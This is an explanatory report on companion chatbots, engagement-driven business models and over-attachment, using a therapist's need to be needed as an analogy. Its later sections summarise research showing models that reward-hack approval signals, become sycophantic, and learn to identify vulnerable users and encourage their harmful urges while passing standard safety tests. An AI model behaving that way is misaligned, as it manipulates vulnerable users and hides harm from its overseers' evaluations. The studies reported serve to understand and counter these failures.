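# Engagement incentives as a company's blind spot in companion AI

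## What is over-attachment to companion AI, and how do companies gain from engagement?

Companion AI is any chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether as a friend, confidant, romantic partner or stand-in for a therapist. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika sells one-to-one companionship by subscription, Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them, and Chai is another of the most-downloaded companion apps. A general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also counts when someone regularly confides in it, even if other people use it only for practical tasks.

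Such uses are common. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites research in which 48.7% of people with self-reported mental health concerns had turned to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for support. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that US state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts on Character.AI alone, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

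### Attachment and over-attachment

Over-attachment is an emotional bond with an AI that the user cannot easily loosen and that harms the user's life or other relationships. Heavy use, enjoyment and ordinary attachment do not by themselves meet both conditions. Someone who role-plays for five hours on a Saturday and forgets the app until the next weekend is only a heavy user. An attached user may take comfort in the conversations and miss them during an outage, yet still sleep, work and see friends as before.

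The signs of over-attachment are distress at separation (such as when the service goes down or an update changes a character's manner), repeated failed attempts to leave, and replacing people with the AI. None of these is enough without other signs and evidence of harm, since a user may grieve for a lost character and recover within a week.

It is hard to say how many people are over-attached to companion AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, in which four in five British 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI companion and 17% had felt dependent on one. The 17% figure doesn't measure over-attachment, because it doesn't show whether any harm followed. The Bureau also spoke to the director of Tech Justice Law, a group that has helped to sue Character.AI. Hundreds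 of people and families have contacted the group about chatbots, and the harms they describe include emotional dependency, lost sleep and withdrawal from real-life relationships. People who contact a litigation group already think they have a grievance, so these accounts show that such cases occur but not how often.

Attachment alone also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because companions do seem to relieve loneliness. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, quotes the main result of six studies that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published together in 2024. An AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and better than watching YouTube videos. Another research team, whose work Grohol reviews, followed users of a social chatbot who knew they were talking to a machine, and found that their trust,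 self-disclosure and well-being all increased over time.

Relief from loneliness is worth having. Grohol cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies in which loneliness, social isolation and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. But Grohol also notes that lonely people are more likely to start using a companion, which makes it hard to compare users with non-users, and that the long-term effects are still poorly understood. Older research on loneliness and internet use suggests why those effects might differ from person to person. Time online helped some people return to human company, while others, especially those who already found human contact threatening, used it to avoid people and became more isolated. Companion AI could plausibly divide its users in the same way, but this is a guess based on a related technology.

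### What companies measure

Engagement is how much people use a product. Daily active users are the people who open it on a given day, session length is how long they stay each time, and retention is the share of users who come back after a given period.

Suppose 1,000 people install a companion app on 1 March and 200 of them open it on 31 March, so thirty-day retention is 20%. If nobody else has installed the app, those 200 are also its daily active users. If 190 of them use it for half an hour each that day and the other ten use it for four hours each, the total is 8,100 minutes. That is an average of about 40 minutes per user, and the ten heaviest users account for about 30% of the total. If the 200 users opened the app 600 times that day, the average session lasted 13.5 minutes.

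The company can't tell from these figures whether the ten users are writing a fantasy novel or have stopped seeing their friends, and both count as success on a dashboard. The signs of over-attachment appear mostly in users' sleep, work and friendships, which such measures don't record.

Real apps show a similar spread. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter and has since sold it, told the Bureau that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day there, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. The top 1% therefore accounted for 6% to 8% of all time spent on the platform. Character.AI reported 20 million monthly users in early 2024, and they averaged 75 minutes a day according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

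### How companies earn

Companies in this market have four main sources of money, and each gives them a reason to care about a somewhat different number.

A user on a flat subscription pays the same for ten minutes a month as for a hundred hours, so the company gains from extra use only if it leads free users to start paying or paying users to stay. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month. Replika charges for voice calls, role-play and relationship modes. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* estimates that Replika brought in $24 million to $30 million a year, even though it had about 2 million users to Character.AI's 20 million. Sacra expects apps that lead with subscriptions to optimise for deeper one-to-one attachment and higher spending per user. This is an analyst's forecast, not a finding about how Replika behaves, but it is plausible because a customer who feels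 bound to a companion is unlikely to cancel the subscription.

The way companies gain from engagement is easier to see at the small end of the market. Noé Campo, who runs an app called Seewa AI alone from Paris, told the Bureau that he allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Users can design a character for free but meet the paywall when they click to create it. If they stay away for several days, an automated system sends them an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo's account is useful mainly because he is candid. His business earns about $100 a month, so it proves little about the large apps.

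In-app purchases tie income to use more tightly. Wrtn Technologies, a Seoul company, runs storytelling apps in South Korea and Japan in which users buy credits and spend them on each message. Juro Osawa of The Information reported that the apps bring in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 monthly users, or about $17 each. Heavy users pay proportionally more under this scheme, as Sacra notes, so the company earns the most from people who struggle to stop.

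Advertisers pay per view, click or resulting sale, so companies can earn money from free users, and more use creates more places to show ads. *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement*, a case study by Liftoff, the advertising company that did the work, recommends ads as a complement to subscriptions because they earn by "scaling with usage".

ChatGPT is the largest experiment of this kind. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would test ads on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier, the $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It describes advertising as one pillar of the business, alongside subscriptions, corporate customers and fees from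 software developers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. It puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week.

OpenAI has made promises relevant to over-attachment. In its January principles, it wrote "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and committed to keeping ads away from conversations about mental health and from users it knows or predicts to be under 18. In October it added that its placement checks help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If those checks work, OpenAI earns little or nothing from advertisers when someone spends a long night confiding in ChatGPT. It would gain indirectly, because a user who returns to talk about a divorce may also ask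 about hotels the next day, in a conversation where ads can appear.

OpenAI's ad billing does not always reward longer conversations. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and a short exchange with someone about to buy a tent may well be worth more than an hour of small talk. Critics worry more about how advertising could affect a model's training than about where the ads appear. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company had tuned the model to raise advertising revenue. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the answers, but outsiders cannot verify this or its statement about time spent.

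The last source is investors. In 2023 they put $150 million into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z. In July 2025, Sacra still estimated its revenue at only $30 million a year. Investors at that stage are paying for income they hope to see, and fast growth in devoted users is the closest thing they have to evidence of it. A company can therefore gain from engagement long before it makes a profit.

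### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Under this US procedure, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Earlier that year, it had settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide. But Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that the court papers indicate the business could not have covered its costs even without the legal bills.

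The figures come from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, reported in Koebler's article and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

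Companies do not necessarily earn more when lonely users talk to their companions more. Every reply costs money to compute, so costs rise with every conversation. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) makes this point about companion apps in general. On a flat subscription, the most devoted user may be the least profitable, and a company that looked only at this month's accounts might prefer subscribers who pay and rarely log in.

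Losing money, however, did not end Character.AI's interest in engagement and probably strengthened it. The company cut staff and moved to cheaper chips and models, but it also began showing ads in its app in mid-2025 and selling in-app purchases in early 2026. Both can turn heavy use from a cost into a source of income. Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) that ad revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months.

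According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on 2 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million, chiefly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Harrison Dupré identified the winning firm's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment company, and reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale over children's data. Character.AI says that the buyer will receive no under-18 accounts and that this is not a sale of data to a data broker. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the platform so that people can carry on where they left off, and those continuing relationships are a good part of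 what the buyer is paying for.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that companies earning, or hoping to earn, from being needed will judge badly whether their users need them too much, rather as a therapist with a need to be needed may misjudge when a client is ready to leave. The claim calls this bias a blind spot because the company is badly placed to notice it. The proposed remedy is for outsiders to monitor what the company measures, rewards and earns from, as well as what its chatbot says and does. A person could accept that the bias exists and still reject this remedy. If outside tests of the chatbot caught every harmful effect of the bias, regulators would have little need to know its source.

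## What is a practitioner's need to be needed, and why is it a reason for outside supervision?

A practitioner's need to be needed is a wish for clients to depend on them. Many people become therapists or counsellors partly because they like being useful, and that does no harm by itself. It becomes a problem when the wish affects decisions that should be based on the client's interests, especially the decision about when to end treatment. Psychotherapists class the need to be needed as a form of countertransference, their term for a practitioner's emotional reactions to a client, and have argued for more than a century about what to do with such reactions.

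### From obstacle to information

The International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) traces the word "countertransference" to a 1909 letter from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, to his colleague Carl Jung. Jung had had a love affair with Sabina Spielrein, who had been his patient. Freud consoled him that such experiences were painful but hard to avoid, and that they helped analysts master countertransference, which he called "a permanent problem for us".

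Freud (1910) introduced countertransference publicly in *The Future Prospects of Psycho-Analytic Therapy*, a lecture to fellow analysts. He said it arises when the patient influences the physician's unconscious feelings. It is the counterpart of transference, in which patients direct feelings from earlier relationships at the therapist. Freud treated countertransference as an obstacle that analysts had to recognise in themselves and overcome, because he believed no analyst gets further with a patient than their own inner conflicts allow. His remedy was self-analysis, which the analyst should begin before seeing patients and never stop. He thought anyone who couldn't manage it should give up treating patients by analysis.

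By 1912, Freud had less faith in self-examination. In a paper of advice to practising physicians that year, he borrowed the phrase "blind spot" from his colleague Wilhelm Stekel for the gap that each unresolved repression leaves in an analyst's perception. He thought that studying one's own dreams was enough for many people but not for everyone, and he now backed the Zurich analysts' rule that a future analyst should first be analysed by someone else. The change fits his own theory, because a conflict that keeps something out of a person's awareness will probably keep doing so while that person looks inward for it.

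In the same paper, Freud thought the most dangerous feeling for an analyst of his day was therapeutic ambition, the wish to use a disputed new method to achieve something that would impress other people. He also cautioned against trying to make something excellent out of a recovering patient, and told physicians to go by the patient's capacities instead of their own wishes. In both cases the practitioner wants something for themselves and can easily mistake it for devotion, though neither wish is quite the need to be needed.

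Most analysts continued to treat countertransference as an impediment for the next four decades. Caldwell and Joyce note that Sándor Ferenczi and other Hungarian analysts had been interested in the analyst's emotional responses since the 1920s, but that wider interest came only after Paula Heimann read a paper to a congress in 1949. In *On Counter-Transference* (1950), Heimann argued that the analyst's feelings are a source of information about the patient.

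Suppose a therapist feels unusually protective of one client but no others that week. On Freud's view, the therapist should find the conflict behind this feeling and stop it from interfering. On Heimann's view, the therapist would also ask what the client is doing to cause it. Perhaps the client presents every choice as too hard to make alone, and makes friends and colleagues feel protective too.

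Both can be right about the same feeling, since it may reveal something about the client and still bias the therapist. Heimann warned that her approach did not excuse an analyst's shortcomings. But it does allow a therapist who doesn't want to lose a client to conveniently mistake that reluctance for a fear of separation picked up from the client. Sometimes the fear really is the client's, and a therapist working alone has no good way to tell.

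*Therapists' Experiences with Countertransference*, a University of Ottawa thesis, takes the usual modern definition from Gelso and Hayes. That definition is closer to Freud's and covers therapists' reactions to clients that stem from the therapists' own unresolved conflicts and vulnerabilities. The need to be needed fits it well. The need might come from a childhood spent looking after a parent, or from a lonely year, and a particular client then triggers it.

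### A client who is ready to stop

In an invented case, Maya starts seeing a therapist, Helen, because she has had panic attacks since a car crash. Ten months later she is driving again, hasn't had an attack since the summer, and says she is thinking of stopping therapy. Helen points out that the anniversary of the crash is six weeks away and suggests staying until then. The anniversary passes without trouble. When Maya brings up stopping again, Helen asks whether she wants to leave because they have just begun to talk about her father. In January Maya changes jobs, and Helen advises against ending therapy during such a big change. In March Maya has one bad night, which Helen takes as a sign that there is more to do.

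A good therapist might give any of these reasons. Anniversaries can bring symptoms back, and some clients do leave to avoid a painful subject. A colleague who heard about just one of these conversations would probably agree with Helen. Comparing them shows the problem: Helen treats calm as fragile and trouble as proof that Maya still needs therapy, so nothing that could happen to Maya would count as a reason to stop.

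Helen isn't lying to anyone, but she looks forward to her Thursdays with Maya more than she realizes. Her own daughter moved abroad last year, and Maya is warm and grateful.

Helen could still be right about Maya, who might relapse a month after leaving. Therapists can also make the opposite mistake and find clinical-sounding reasons to discharge a client who exhausts them. So a long course of therapy isn't evidence of a need to be needed. It would be more telling if Helen couldn't say what would persuade her that Maya was ready to leave.

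### Why someone else has to look

The argument for bringing in an outsider has five steps:

1. The practitioner gains from the client's dependence. Helen gets company, gratitude and a sense that she matters.
2. The gain colours the practitioner's judgement. Helen finds the reasons for continuing more convincing than she otherwise would.
3. The bias feels like care. Helen experiences her reluctance as concern for Maya.
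4. The client is badly placed to object. Maya trusts Helen's opinion of her condition more than her own.
5. Someone else must therefore look at the decision.

This bias is harder to catch than an ordinary temptation because it resembles care. A therapist who wanted to borrow money from a client would feel that something was wrong. Helen feels warmth towards Maya, which is roughly what she thinks a therapist should feel, so she has no reason to stop and check. The Ottawa thesis cites a related observation by Friedman and Gelso (2000) that some countertransference reactions seem positive but shift the focus towards the therapist.

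Maya finds it hard to object for several reasons. She came for help because she could no longer trust her own reactions, and she feels she owes Helen a good deal. Helen also has the authority to interpret her objections, and can describe a wish to leave as avoidance. Freud's 1912 paper contains an extreme example. He wrote that when analyst and patient disagree about whether the patient has already mentioned something, the analyst is usually right, and the patient is remembering an intention to speak that resistance had blocked. Freud may often have been correct, but a patient could hardly win such an argument. Few therapists would now claim that much, though Maya would find it nearly as hard to prove that she isn't avoiding the subject of her father.

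The final step is weaker than the others. Neither Helen nor Maya can judge the matter well, but that doesn't mean a third person can. That person would need to see enough of the case and have no similar stake in it. The argument also leaves open who that person should be. Whether the same five steps describe a company is a separate question.

### The fee is a separate interest

Helen also charges for her time. If Maya pays $150 a week and stays six months longer than she needs to, she spends $3,900 on 26 extra sessions. Helen earns more from this only if no one on her waiting list would have taken the Thursday hour straight away.

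Her emotional gain is different, because a new client would fill the hour but wouldn't replace Maya. A therapist on a fixed salary or a volunteer on a helpline can need to be needed just as badly. A therapist who has few clients and rent to pay might also keep a client on for the money without feeling much about them.

The two interests also call for different remedies. Maya knows what she pays and can ask herself whether it is worth it, and an employer can remove most of the financial interest by paying therapists a salary. Helen's loneliness doesn't appear on Maya's bill, and a salary wouldn't remove it. But money can also bias people without their noticing, so a therapist may not see how a fee affects her even though she knows what she charges.

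### How much countertransference matters

Hayes, Gelso and colleagues (2018) pooled results from separate studies in three meta-analyses, looking at therapists' countertransference reactions, how well therapists managed them, and how clients fared.

| What the studies compared | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countertransference reactions and therapy outcomes | −0.16 (−0.30 to −0.03) | 14 | 973 |
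| Management of countertransference and reactions | −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.10) | 13 | 1,065 |
| Management of countertransference and therapy outcomes | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.60) | 9 | 392 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Stronger reactions in therapists went with slightly worse outcomes, but they account for less than 3% of the differences between clients' results. Managing those reactions well accounts for about 15%, which is a lot for a single quality in a therapist.

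These figures support the view that a practitioner's feelings can interfere with the work, and that practitioners differ in how well they handle them. They don't show that the feelings cause the worse results. Very distressed clients may provoke stronger reactions and also improve less, whoever treats them. Therapists who manage their feelings well may be better in other respects too. The result for management and outcomes rests on only nine studies with about 44 participants each, and results varied significantly between studies in all three analyses.

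The research also combines many kinds of reaction, including anger, boredom and attraction, so the need to be needed might do more or less damage than the average. A study of symptoms could miss its typical harm altogether, because a client like Maya gets better and then stays too long.

### The duty to end therapy

The current version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code took effect in 2017. Under Standard 10.10, psychologists must end therapy once it is "reasonably clear" that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. In most cases they must first discuss the ending with the client and suggest other places to go for help.

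The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* presents this as part of a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the interests of someone who has entrusted their welfare to you. Similarly, under *Unnecessary Treatment* from the CRPO, Ontario's regulator of psychotherapists, a therapist may provide therapy only if the client has a reasonable prospect of benefiting, and must raise the option of stopping when therapy no longer works. The regulator's guidance also lists independence from therapy among the goals of therapy.

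The APA code also has a rule on conflicts of interest, Standard 3.06, which bars psychologists from taking on a professional role when personal, financial or other interests could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity or expose the client to exploitation. The wording covers both Helen's loneliness and her fee. But it can't sensibly forbid either outright, because almost every private therapist gains financially when clients stay, and most enjoy being helpful. Maya's protection would have to come mainly from the duty to end therapy.

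The main weakness of that duty is that Helen is the first person who has to apply it. The duty begins when it becomes reasonably clear that Maya no longer needs therapy, and Helen's bias keeps her from seeing this. Standard 2.06 has a similar gap. It requires psychologists who become aware of personal problems that may interfere with their work to take steps such as getting professional consultation, but Helen isn't aware of having a problem. The standard is stricter about taking on new work, where it applies to what psychologists "know or should know". An ethics committee could also judge Helen's conduct afterwards by what a reasonable psychologist would have seen, but probably only if somebody complained, and Maya is unlikely to because she is grateful.

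A December 2024 draft revision of APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* would go somewhat further. It would require psychologists to assess their own competence continually, with feedback from sources such as peer consultation, whether or not they had noticed a problem. They would also have to end services that "may" harm the client, whereas the present rule refers to harm already under way. Another part of the draft, a principle about identifying biases that put psychologists' interests ahead of their clients' well-being, describes the need to be needed rather well, but APA can enforce only its standards, not its principles. The revision was still a draft in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of convention sessions.

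### What a supervisor sees

In clinical supervision, a therapist regularly discusses cases with another practitioner, usually a more experienced one. The supervisor mainly examines the therapist's work, unlike the second analyst Freud proposed as a remedy in 1912, who would examine the therapist's mind. In the United States, supervision is mainly part of training, and a licensed psychologist such as Helen could practise for decades without it.

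If Helen had a supervisor, that person could notice things she can't. They would hear about the anniversary, the father, the new job and the bad night one after another, and could ask what Helen would accept as a sign that Maya was ready. They might see that Helen's other grateful clients also stay a long time, or that she talks about Maya more than about clients in greater difficulty. The supervisor wouldn't need to be wiser than Helen to see this, because they wouldn't miss Maya on Thursdays if she left.

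But most of what the supervisor knows comes from Helen. She chooses which cases to bring and which parts of a conversation to repeat. If she sincerely believes that Maya was avoiding the subject of her father, she will describe the session that way. Notes don't solve this, because the person taking them selects what to write down, as Freud pointed out in 1912. He added that even exact reports were no substitute for being present at the analysis. Recordings help more, but they reveal little about Maya's life between sessions, which is the best evidence of her recovery.

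Therapists also hold things back on purpose. Trainees have a particular reason to, since their supervisor often decides whether they pass. Researchers have studied what trainees conceal, including their countertransference. Supervisors may also have interests of their own. One who works for a clinic with unfilled appointments may not press Helen to let clients go, and one who enjoys being Helen's mentor may share her need to be needed.

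### Whether supervision helps clients

Research gives only modest support to supervision as a remedy. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) analysed five years of records from a non-profit mental health centre, covering 6,521 clients, 175 trainee therapists and 23 supervisors. They found that differences between supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clients' improvement.

*Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* (Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test at a university counselling centre with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors. Clients improved by an average of 7.91 points on a standard questionnaire. Like the original, the replication found no differences between supervisors, and a supervisor's degree or experience made little difference.

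Both studies compared supervisors with one another rather than comparing supervision with no supervision, so they cannot show whether supervision helps. The results would look the same whether all the supervisors helped equally or none helped at all. The studies were also not designed to detect therapy that goes on too long. If Maya had filled in the questionnaire, her recovery would have counted as a success for Helen and for Helen's supervisor.

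Other evidence is thin but a little more favourable. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) summarise several earlier reviews in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*. In one, Keum and Wang found a small positive correlation between what happens in supervision and how therapy goes, though it varied widely between studies. In another, Kühne and colleagues concluded that supervision seems to benefit the therapists who receive it, but they found only 15 empirical studies and called for more rigorous ones. *Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, published in the magazine of the US family therapists' association (AAMFT), similarly describes the research on client outcomes as sparse and its findings as inconsistent.

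So the case for supervision rests mostly on the reasoning about blind spots. That reasoning shows why Helen shouldn't be the only judge of whether Maya still needs her, but not that an hour a week with a colleague who hears only Helen's side will correct the mistake.

Another check, routine outcome monitoring, avoids part of this problem by asking clients directly. They regularly fill in a short questionnaire about how they are doing, and the therapist follows the scores. Miller, Hubble and colleagues, in *Beyond Measures and Monitoring*, report that more than a dozen randomised trials and several meta-analyses support it, which is stronger evidence than supervision has. They also warn that any such tool is only as good as the therapist who uses it. Maya's scores would have been steady since the summer, and Helen could have explained them away as she did everything else. A supervisor looking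 at the same scores could at least have asked Helen why Maya was still coming.

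## How does pressure for retention get into a model's behaviour?

Helen wants Maya to stay and also judges whether Maya needs to. In a company, the people who need the money may never meet the people who shape the chatbot, but the pressure for retention still passes between them through metrics.

Lantern, an invented company, sells a companion app for $10 a month. Its board wants revenue to grow by a quarter next year, and the finance team finds that the cheapest way to achieve this is to lose fewer subscribers, so product managers start tracking thirty-day retention. The model team ships a change every two weeks and can't wait a month to learn whether each one helped, so its managers give it a target it can measure sooner, the share of users who come back on a given day. Engineers test several versions on small groups of users and release the one with the highest daily return rate. None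 of this requires anyone at Lantern to want users to become dependent, and the engineer who chooses the version may never have seen the revenue plan.

Meta has documented the later steps of such a path in detail. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company developed the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to improve engagement, and they judged each new version mainly by how much it raised engagement among real users. Before Meta would deploy a version, it also had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

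Other developers may not think about engagement in this way. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports that competition creates pressure for retention, but that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories told him it "isn't remotely on their radar". This account is second-hand and dates from before ChatGPT carried ads. Even if it is accurate, pressure for retention could still affect a model's behaviour. An engineer can train a model to please users without thinking about retention, and if pleased users tend to come back, the effect is much the same.

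### Chai's experiment

The companion app Chai published an early demonstration of how pressure for retention gets into a model's behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that commercial companies often aim to optimise retention, but that testing it is slow and expensive. They therefore looked for quicker signs of retention in the conversations themselves.

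The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. Under one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent more messages, and the last replies before the user left counted as failures. Under another, a reply failed if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one. The researchers then trained a small reward model to predict how well a reply would score, without changing the chat model. For each user message, the chat model produced four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

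They measured the effect with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour. Conversations grew by up to 70%. A thirty-day test on new users compared three things that the reward model could predict:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
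| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so the best result would raise a retention rate of 20% to about 26%. Oddly, the target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. People were more likely to return to a chatbot whose replies they didn't need to redo. This suggests that users come back partly because the replies are good, so a company pursuing retention will sometimes improve its product.

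The chat model was tiny by today's standards, and the method could only choose among replies the model would have produced anyway. It still raised retention by almost a third. The gain in conversation length also kept growing as the researchers gave the reward model more data, which a popular app collects for free.

### The reward as a weighted sum

Training on user feedback can go further than choosing among replies, because it changes which replies the model tends to produce. The model generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If a developer combines a score for quality with a score for user approval, the reward for an answer is

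R = αQ + βA

Here Q is the quality of the answer as trained raters would judge it, A is how likely the user is to approve of it, and α and β are the weights the developer gives to Q and A.

A user who has stopped speaking to her sister after an argument might ask a model whether she was right. Suppose a candid answer that raises the sister's side scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If α, the weight on quality, is 1 and β, the weight on approval, is zero, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.6. It is still ahead at a β of 0.2, by 0.88 to 0.78, but at 0.5 the flattering answer leads by 1.05 to 1.00. The flattering answer scores higher once β/α exceeds the quality it gives up divided by the approval it gains, which here is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Giving users' opinions more weight can therefore lead a model to flatter them even if nobody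 has told it to.

The tipping point also depends on how far apart the two answers' quality scores are. If raters had given them 0.72 and 0.70, a β of just over 0.04 would be enough. Raters can check a calculation or a piece of code, but they often disagree about what to say to someone who has fallen out with her sister. A small weight on approval might therefore change how a model talks about people's lives without affecting its arithmetic.

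*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by another Meta team on the company's general assistant. The team measured approval by the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can leave on an answer, partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of answers that a new user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three models with different weights on Love. They applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three for every answer, but more weight on one score still reduced the influence of the others on the model.

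| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained to get more Love reactions (hearts) from users became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat. The researchers also noticed that proper refusals sometimes got lower approval scores, because users rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request.

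The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so training on hearts made the model say goodbye more often, in some conversations at every turn. This did little to keep people talking. Training optimises whatever the developer measures, which can fail to serve the company as well as the user. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a small and probably unusual group of users shaped how the model behaved with everyone else.

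In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added a comparable signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or their interests.

### Whether users really prefer flattery

The formula favours flattery only if users approve of it, and they generally do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a bot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who got affirmation were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants across the experiments still rated the affirming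 answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those affirmed in the live chat rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher.

The same researchers tested 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Approval training may explain some of this, but a model can also pick up flattery from the human writing it first learns from, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

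Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so their participants may just have disliked being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

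Nearly half of these people wanted something other than flattery. A company could serve both groups by letting users choose, but if it releases one default model, it will probably give everyone what the majority liked.

Both results are based on what people say after a short conversation, which may not match what they do over months. But a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the appeal at least doesn't fade quickly. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot every other day felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

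### When only a few users reward bad advice

Most people don't want a chatbot to encourage them to take drugs, and would mark it down for trying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that this disapproval does not necessarily protect the few who do want such encouragement.

The researchers trained models, mainly a small version of Meta's Llama 3, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing. Most of the simulated users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Each conversation began with background about the user, which for the minority included hints that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

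Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. It learned this because the reward depends on users' approval. Encouraging everybody loses the approval of 98% of users, and giving everybody proper advice loses the approval of the other 2%. A model that uses the hints to decide which response to give gets approval from all of them.

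The usual precautions did not work well. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained when 2% of users were vulnerable looked no different from the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in a travel-booking setting it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking people out of booking instead.

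When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This is uncomfortably similar to Helen, who experienced her reluctance to let Maya go as concern for Maya. But a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what produced its answer, so the resemblance may be superficial.

Williams and colleagues showed that if some users would reward such advice and reveal this in conversation, a model can learn in training to identify them without anyone at the company looking for them. The results can't show how many real people would reward it, because the vulnerability was built into the simulated users. But people tell companion chatbots a great deal, and someone who says that the chatbot is the only one who listens gives about as clear a hint as the simulated users did.

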